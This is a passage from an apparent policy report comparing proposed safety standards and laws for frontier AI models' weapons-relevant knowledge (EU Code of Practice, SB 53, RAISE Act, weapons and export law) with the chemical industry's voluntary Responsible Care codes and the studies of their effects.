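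Companies that write a standard also have an incentive to choose limits their own models already meet. They could equally choose requirements that they can afford more easily than a smaller competitor can. 李 reports worries that the authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open-weight models. The organisers expect to leave those developers and Meta out of the first round of assessments. That spares them the cost, but it leaves out the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

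Choosing independent leaders would help only partly. 李 lists Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser, although the organisers had not yet contacted everyone on the list. If Barnes accepted, she would advise a body that sets the qualifications for auditors while running an organisation that audits that body's members.

The case for having industry write the first draft of a standard is still fairly strong, because developers know which tests work and waiting three years for ISO would leave many generations of models without a common rule. The case for giving industry final approval is much weaker. Companies could write the draft quickly, publish it for comment and let NIST or another public body decide whether it is strict enough, which is closer to how FINRA works.

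### Published criteria and secret tests

A standard is most useful when anyone can read its requirements. A company can then prepare for an assessment, and a critic can object that the requirements are too weak. But attackers could use detailed criteria for dangerous biology to learn which steps matter most, and published test questions may end up in the training data of later models.

Scale AI therefore did not publish the DualChem questions. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop, so the test can still measure improvement. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that also withholds its test data from developers.

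Most of a standard can be public even if the test questions are not. Its writers could publish the categories of hazard, the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who mark the answers, the method for counting refusals and the pass mark. A separate organisation would hold the questions and replace them regularly.

A company that fails a secret test can fairly complain that it can't see which answers it got wrong. An expert with the right clearance who works for neither the company nor the tester could review disputed answers. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to notice because outsiders can't check the test, so a second team needs to check it before anyone relies on the scores.

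### One international standard or several national ones

A hosted model can have users in almost every country, so one international standard would save developers from repeating similar tests and make it harder for them to choose the country with the most lenient rules. Purely national rules can have side effects in other countries. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality quickly enough, so it turned both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026).

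Political support for common standards is growing but incomplete. In November, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had yet explained how the promises would be enforced.

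National governments can act sooner and attach penalties. Australia announced on November 10 that it would make its AI Standards compulsory for frontier developers and propose a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and no threshold for which models the law would cover. If several countries set their own hazard levels, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes for the United States, a model could be in a high hazard category in one country and unrestricted in another.

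It is probably best for countries to agree on definitions and test methods internationally and run the secret tests nationally. Countries that trust each other could accept each other's results. National pass marks might still differ, but a regulator in Canberra would know what a result from London meant. The OPCW already works somewhat like this for chemical analysis, with common procedures and designated laboratories in many countries.

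Some limits may be simple enough for governments to agree on directly. On December 4, King Charles and AI companies presented ten non-binding principles that call for international "red lines", particularly on biological weapons, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reported. At ISO's usual pace, SC 42 would finish its standard on how to test generative AI more than a year after that summit.

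## Meeting legal duties with voluntary standards

Lawmakers can make AI companies follow safety rules without waiting for an international standard. California and New York hold a company to the framework it wrote for itself, so in California the company mostly decides how much protection is enough. The EU accepts a voluntary code as one way to show compliance. Older laws on weapons, explosives and exports set requirements directly and apply to everyone, whatever tools they use. In a weapons prosecution, a court decides what the law forbids.

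### Which models the new laws cover

The AI laws identify the most capable models mainly by the computing used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

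training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

That is about a fifth of the EU threshold and 2% of the American one, so the best-studied biological design tool is below both. It would probably fall outside these laws even if it were larger, because they cover only general-purpose models.

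The EU threshold may also cover too many chatbots. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ within a few years, and urged the European Commission to raise the threshold or consider capabilities as well.

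### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice supplies that detail in a safety and security chapter of ten commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

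CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Conventional explosives are not among them. METR's template for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), describes the CBRN category as covering accidents as well as attacks.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what a signatory has to do:

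1. Write a framework that defines levels of risk, the protections for each level, and an estimate of when the company's models will reach the next one.
2. Finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
3. Run light tests during development and a full risk assessment before release. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
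4. Review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk has become unacceptable.

Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to someone's health within 15.

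Each company still chooses its own levels of risk. It must justify them to a regulator, which most voluntary frameworks don't require, but two signatories could justify different limits. The Code encourages safeguards that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but it sets no maximum for false positives. A company must normally have outside evaluators test its model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

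The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. Meta must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

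For companies that sign the Code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it, and Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A harmonised European standard would protect companies more, because regulators must presume that a company following one meets the duties the standard covers. No such standard exists for the weapons knowledge of general-purpose models.

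The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge how strictly the Commission will examine CBRN assessments. Staffing may limit that scrutiny, since the experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

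### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, shows that the final version closely follows California's law.

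| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
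| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on the most serious risks | None in the final version |

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Helping someone kill 60 people with a conventional bomb would not meet that part of the definition.

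The definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that an earlier chatbot gave it too. Otherwise, each new model could add a little uplift over the last, and the total could become large. It is less clear whether scattered public facts are "substantially similar" to a finished plan that a model assembled from them.

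Neither law sets a capability threshold or a minimum for safeguards. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill required developers to explain their approach but didn't prescribe particular standards. The text published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but doesn't require them to adopt any.

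A company that promises in its framework to test each new model with 100 novices breaks the law if it then tests one with only 20. But it can lawfully lower the number to 20 if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Under the incident rules, an event involving a chemical or biological weapon generally counts as an incident only once someone has suffered harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model gave a user workable instructions and the police arrested that user before anyone was harmed, the developer would probably have nothing to report under either law. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it too applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident.

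Penalties are also limited. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, while California's $1 million per violation is 0.01% of that revenue. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Read literally, the penalty clauses for broken frameworks and unreported incidents cover only large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue would have to report incidents but would not face these penalties if it did not.

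Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might not have protected the OpenAI employees who believe they lost their jobs over contact with them. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Illinois SB 315 will add audits in 2028.

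New York has one advantage, a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to fund this office, which can also write further reporting rules.

Both states can also turn voluntary federal guidance into a binding rule. If a federal guidance document on incident reporting is at least as strict as the state's rules, the state can designate it, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the guidance but fails to follow it breaks state law. NIST could therefore write a document that some companies would have to obey, although NIST itself cannot enforce it.

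### The US federal and British positions

As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently passed no law that set safety rules for frontier models or overrode the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as National Law Review reported. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could still replace it with weaker or stronger rules.

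Federal policy otherwise relies on voluntary testing agreements and the White House Accord. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026), Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for government review to replace this voluntary consultation. A bipartisan Senate bill to expand DNA screening, the related safeguard on materials, had not moved since January, according to Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026).

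Britain is in a similar position. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had apparently not introduced a bill to create them by December 2026.

### Weapons, explosives and export law

The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind states, which must then pass criminal laws that bind people and companies. US law makes it a crime to knowingly develop or make a chemical weapon, or to help anyone do so "in any manner". Britain has the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. None of these laws exempts help given through software.

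Laws on instruction come closer to what a chatbot does. US federal law bans teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing such information, if the person doing so intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A 2017 EU directive requires member states to punish instruction in explosives and hazardous substances for terrorist purposes.

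Export controls cover technical information as well as goods. A company may need a licence to send foreigners instructions for producing a listed chemical or pathogen, even by email. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. US and EU rules generally exempt information that is already public.

US nuclear law is unusual because information about weapons design can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The same theory could in principle apply to a design that a model worked out by itself, but courts would probably not accept it.

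### Where intent must be proved

Liability under most of these laws depends on what the defendant knew or wanted. A model has no intent in law, so a prosecutor has to show that someone who developed or ran it had the required knowledge or purpose.

| Law | State of mind required | Risk for a developer who didn't know of the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| US chemical weapons law | Knowledge | Low |
| US ban on weapons instruction | Intent to help with a violent crime, or knowledge of the recipient's plan | Low |
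| EU terrorism directive | Intentional instruction, knowing its terrorist purpose | Low |
| British ban on weapons training | Prosecutors must disprove an innocent purpose once the defendant raises evidence of one | Unclear for automated answers |
| German War Weapons Control Act | Gross negligence can be enough for assisting weapons development | Possible |
| US export controls | None for civil penalties, wilfulness for crimes | Possible |

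Developers know in general that some users are malicious, but rarely which ones. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that such general awareness did not make social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack. But those companies had only carried other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, a concession no AI developer is likely to make.

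Monitoring makes a developer's liability harder to judge. A company that never reads flagged conversations may never gain the knowledge that a prosecutor has to prove, while one whose reviewer reads a user's plan and leaves the account open is at much greater legal risk. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge in US law, but simply having no monitoring system may not. Lawmakers could counter this incentive to avoid monitoring by requiring some of it and protecting companies that act promptly on what they find.

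### A small firm with a chemistry model

Suppose 15 people in Rotterdam train a model to design molecules and predict how toxic they are. They offer it online to customers in Europe, Britain and the United States. It has one billion parameters and 100 billion units of training data, so training took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

| Rules | Do they apply? |
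|---|---|
| AI Act duties for systemic-risk models, and the safety chapter | No. The model is too small and too specialised |
| AI Act duties for other general-purpose models | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Probably not, since designing molecules is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No |
| Weapons and explosives laws | Yes, but most require knowledge or intent |
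| Export controls | Yes, depending on the information and the customer |
| Product liability | Yes, if a defect injures someone |

Using more computing power would not by itself bring the firm under SB 53. The law covers only models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of tasks, and a chemistry model of any size could lack all three. If the firm instead adapted a large general model, it would probably still fall outside the law, because a frontier developer must have used the required computing power itself. Similarly, the EU's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

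These AI laws therefore do not require the firm to test whether its model can design nerve agents or to vet its customers. They also do not require it to report suspicious customers, as a Dutch seller of explosives precursors must.

Export law could create more paperwork for a cautious firm than for a careless one. A firm that sends a foreign customer a route for making a controlled chemical may need a licence. If it instead puts the whole model on the internet for anyone to download, it can argue that the information is public and needs no licence. It is unsettled whether a model's parameters count as the information they can generate.

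Accidents are easier to deal with than weapons. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after December 9, 2026. If an AI model covered by these rules labelled a toxic by-product as harmless and a chemist was injured as a result, the chemist could seek compensation without proving negligence, but would normally have to show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

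California's legislators anticipated this gap. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' foundation models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation. But even that passage is about general models.

### Binding minimum rules or room to learn

Panjabi, who led biosecurity at the White House, argues for agreeing before a crisis on what should trigger action. In 2023, a father and daughter in Cambodia caught bird flu, and the national security adviser asked whether to alert the president. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already chosen sustained spread between people as its trigger. For AI, one of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used a model to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. He wants independent evaluators to look for this before release, since companies can't be the only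 ones deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on.

The argument against setting rules now is that they may be the wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The computing thresholds have already aged badly, even though they are much simpler than a biological test.

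This is a good argument against writing pass marks into a statute, but a weak one against binding rules about procedure. Lawmakers could already require developers to test a version of the model without safeguards, decide beforehand what result would count as dangerous, let an outsider check the work, and report near misses confidentially. These duties would remain useful even if the tests changed. A regulator could revise the tests and numerical limits every year, much as California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions annually from January 2027.

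Whether a specialised model needs a safety assessment should depend on what it is built to do. A tool that designs toxic molecules or viral proteins could need a short assessment whatever its size, while one that predicts the colour of dyes would need none. The assessment might take the Rotterdam firm a few weeks, which is a lot of time for 15 people, so a public laboratory could provide the test questions and run the most hazardous parts.

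## What the chemical industry's safety codes offer and lack

Chemical manufacturers have written their own safety rules since the 1980s under Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that covers health, safety, the environment and security. Researchers have compared its members with other companies over many years, which has not yet been possible for AI safety frameworks. Chemical companies must also obey laws that require materials to be counted and sites to be inspected, so their industry gives some idea of what voluntary codes can achieve and what they leave to governments.

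### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers founded the Responsible Care programme the following year. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. By 2019, companies in 73 countries practised it, including 96 of the 100 largest chemical producers, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Delivering on our Commitments* (2019).

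The chemical industry was worried about its reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one damaged the reputation of all of them.

The original US programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. They prescribed activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing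 to meet the codes.

Outsiders found it hard to learn what members were doing. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in which a consumer group called 192 participating plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. About 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, after the association had introduced peer reviews, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

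The American Chemistry Council now has three codes. Its *Responsible Care Process Safety Code*, launched in 2012, has six practices for reducing the risks of making and handling chemicals. Its *Responsible Care Product Safety Code* has eleven practices, which extend to how people use a product after the sale. Its *Responsible Care Security Code*, which dates from 2002, has ten, including finding weak points at a site and training staff. Cefic, the European industry association, adopted a separate security code with seven practices in 2010, according to its *Responsible Care Security Code Guidance and Best Practice*.

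### How certification works

ACC members must pass an outside audit every three years. According to BSI's *Chemical Responsible Care*, a company can either certify its Responsible Care Management System (RCMS) or choose RC14001, which combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019) requires a company to rank its hazards, set targets, train staff, control changes to its processes, investigate incidents and audit itself, and an RCMS auditor checks for each of these. DNV's *RC14001 & RCMS* explains that the outside auditor visits the headquarters and a sample of sites. A US accreditation body must approve the auditors, according to ANAB's *Accreditation for RC14001*.

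Under RCMS, a company can decline the surveillance audits between its three-yearly audits. According to the *Sector specific scheme requirements RC 14001 RCMS*, it then receives a statement that its system conformed on a single date, instead of a certificate valid for three years. AI certification schemes could usefully make the same distinction, since a model and its safeguards can change within weeks.

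As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company chooses its own scope and performance criteria, so a certificate does not show that a plant's emissions are low.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using a public register to which companies must report their toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its danger:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

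The reportable quantity is the size at which an accidental spill triggers emergency duties under US law. It is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than similar companies, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for each plant's fixed characteristics, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. The results give no sign that membership helped, though they do not prove that it made pollution worse.

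Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, but it does not compare members with non-members, so its figures do not show whether the programme caused either change.

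Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. They looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant in question, such as the circumstances of the company's other plants.

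They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found no average reduction, and only some versions of the analysis showed increases, of 7–9%. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more reliable than the size of the increase.

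### Did members have fewer accidents?

Policymakers recommended Responsible Care as a model before anyone had tested its effect on accidents. After the 2010 BP oil spill, a US national commission proposed a similar programme for offshore drilling. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran then ran what they describe as the first test, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, using 2,963 plants over the same years as their pollution study. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

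Responsible Care members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But members might have had even more accidents without the programme. To estimate the programme's effect, the researchers used a pollution law that already required companies releasing many hazardous air pollutants to reduce them. Joining Responsible Care therefore cost these companies little extra. The researchers believed the legal requirement affected which companies joined but had no direct effect on accidents.

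In their model, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme and had 1.32 with it:

(4.31 − 1.32) / 4.31 ≈ 69%

This reduction was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. It also implies that without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members did. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar ones, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in its early years, but the 69% figure deserves little weight.

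Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to how much a company gained from each improvement. Preventing accidents lowers liability and insurance costs. It can often start with more attention from managers, and workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and some of the chemicals on the register were unregulated, so a company might gain little by releasing less of them. On this view, a voluntary code works best when companies already have a reason to do what it requires.

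### What third-party certification changed

ACC approved compulsory outside certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change. Their method, called difference-in-difference, subtracts the trend among non-members from the trend among members:

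effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In an invented example, accidents per 100 plants fall from 2.0 to 1.5 among members and from 1.8 to 1.4 among non-members. Only 0.1 of the members' reduction is attributed to certification, because accidents also fell by 0.4 among non-members. In the real data, the estimated effect of certification was not statistically significant.

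In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also found no discernible average effect on emissions.

The audits may still have reduced accidents. Li and colleagues had 10,315 yearly observations, which would include only about 130 accidents if accidents were as frequent as in the earlier study. That is too few to detect a modest improvement reliably. There may also have been less room for improvement. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that membership itself no longer significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, and suggested that non-members might have caught up. A 1992 federal safety rule that applied to both groups may have helped them do so.

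Still, nobody should assume that an outside audit of AI developers' management systems will by itself reduce misuse.

### The law around the codes

Chemical safety law mostly depends on how much of a hazardous substance a site holds. Chlorine is a good example because almost every major rule covers it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the exception in the table, since it bans using chlorine as a weapon but does not require companies to declare their stocks.

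| Rule | Main concern | Chlorine that triggers it | What the site must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US process safety management (1992) | Workers | 1,500 pounds | Analyse hazards, control changes, train staff, audit every three years | In force |
| US Risk Management Program (1996) | Neighbours | 2,500 pounds | Model a worst-case release, run a prevention programme, plan for emergencies | In force, with some 2024 additions under review |
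| US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (2007) | Theft and attack | 500 pounds, for theft | Report to the government and, if high-risk, secure the site and vet staff | Lapsed in July 2023 |
| EU Seveso III Directive (2012) | People and the environment | 10 tonnes, with stricter duties from 25 | Write a prevention policy and, at the higher level, a safety report and emergency plans | In force |
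| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Weapons | None | Never use it as a weapon | In force |

The two US rules on chemical accidents contain some of the same requirements as Responsible Care, but they apply whether or not a company belongs to a trade association. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the rule that protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the one that protects people living nearby. In 2024 the EPA added provisions to its rule, including third-party audits after certain accidents. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would reconsider these additions.

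The anti-terrorism standards came closest to the concerns of AI developers, because they dealt with people who want to cause harm. The Department of Homeland Security could inspect high-risk sites and check whether people with access to them had known links to terrorism. Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023 and had apparently not restored it by the end of 2025. ACC members must still follow the Security Code, but a company outside the association may now have no equivalent federal duty. According to FedScoop, the department warned in 2024 that known limitations in US chemical security rules could increase the dangers of AI-assisted research.

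The Seveso rules are named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. National authorities must inspect sites with the strictest duties about once a year and other covered sites about every three years, unless the authorities have set a different schedule in a risk-based plan. The public can also get basic information about the sites' hazards, but few AI developers provide comparable information about their models' chemical hazards.

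### OPCW inspections and the 2026 shortfall

The OPCW checks governments' declarations about their chemical industries. For example, a country must declare any plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. It may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Inspectors visit a selection of declared sites and compare the equipment and records with the declaration. Before the pandemic, they carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

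Governments can make false declarations about their chemical weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared weapons by 2014, but President Bashar al-Assad's government went on using chemical weapons. Inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own reports could be misled in the same way, even if it verified everything in them.

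The OPCW is also short of money. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that member states had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that, as of October, the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution. The unpaid €13.6 million would account for about two-thirds of the shortfall.

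The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told all divisions to pause operational activities from December 1 while they revised their plans for 2027. The pause covers deployments to Syria and training for member states, but its effect on routine industry inspections is unclear. The pause comes at a bad time for the OPCW's new customer-check guidelines, because suppliers are more likely to adopt them if they get training. It also makes the OPCW less likely to write an AI standard soon, despite its expertise.

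### What chemical bodies say about AI

ACC's three codes cover processes, products and security, and none is specifically about AI. The 2019 RCMS requirements don't mention AI. None of ACC, Cefic and the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which coordinates Responsible Care worldwide, appears to have a Responsible Care code on hazardous outputs from AI models, though they may have discussed AI in position papers or advice to members.

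Parts of the Responsible Care Management System (RCMS) would apply to AI as written. Companies must manage changes to their processes, monitor emerging concerns and consider safety, in proportion to the risk, when choosing suppliers. An auditor could reasonably ask how a plant had assessed a new AI control system. It would be harder to argue that the same requirements limit what a chatbot may tell the public.

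The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a group of independent experts, set up a temporary working group on AI in 2025. Such groups usually work for about two years and then advise the director-general, so this group's recommendations may come in 2027. They will not bind AI companies, but member states could use them in national law.

In September 2026, China hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI in chemical safety and security, as part of the OPCW's wider work on the subject. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that nearly 50 participants from 31 countries attended. The workshop's theme was "Trustworthy AI for responsible use", and it included tabletop exercises and site visits. Chinese vice-minister Xie Yuansheng promised to help develop shared AI tools for enforcing the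 chemical weapons ban and to support countries with fewer digital skills. These aims are useful, but they concern using AI to control chemicals, and the article mentions no proposal to limit the chemical advice that AI models give.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A chemical plant can count its stock, so it can notice a theft:

expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − use − sales

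A chemical inventory can reveal missing material because the quantities should add up. If a warehouse starts the month with 1,000 kilograms of a toxic chemical, receives 400, uses 900 and sells 300, it should have 200 left. If staff find 185, someone has to explain the missing 15. An inventory can't detect when a person copies a dangerous answer from a chatbot, because nothing goes missing. Quantity thresholds don't carry over either, because a single answer may be enough for an attacker and can be shared with thousands of people for free. AI developers could still use inventories to track copies of a model's weights, approved users and accounts with special access.

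A chemical leak usually harms the plant's own workers and neighbours, often within minutes, and the source is obvious. Misuse of a model may hurt people in another country months later, and investigators may never connect the attack to the model. A developer can also lose customers by adding stricter safeguards, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. These incentives look more like those for pollution than those for accidents, so the pollution studies are the better guide to what voluntary rules on AI misuse will achieve. The accident studies are more relevant to users who injure themselves by following a model's bad laboratory advice, because those users can complain, sue or stop paying.

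A major attack traced to one company's model would probably damage the whole AI industry, as the Bhopal disaster damaged the chemical industry. That gives developers a reason to raise each other's standards. Small groups generally cooperate more easily, and there are only about a dozen leading AI developers, compared with the roughly 1,500 chemical firms that King and Lenox studied. But companies that release open-weight models can stay outside any agreement.

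ACC can at least threaten to expel a member, and certification gives it evidence to act on. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far an association can punish its members. Enforcement of AI developers' voluntary rules is weaker still, because the Frontier Model Forum has no published penalty for members that ignore its guidance. The penalties developers face for breaking their own frameworks come from laws such as California's SB 53.

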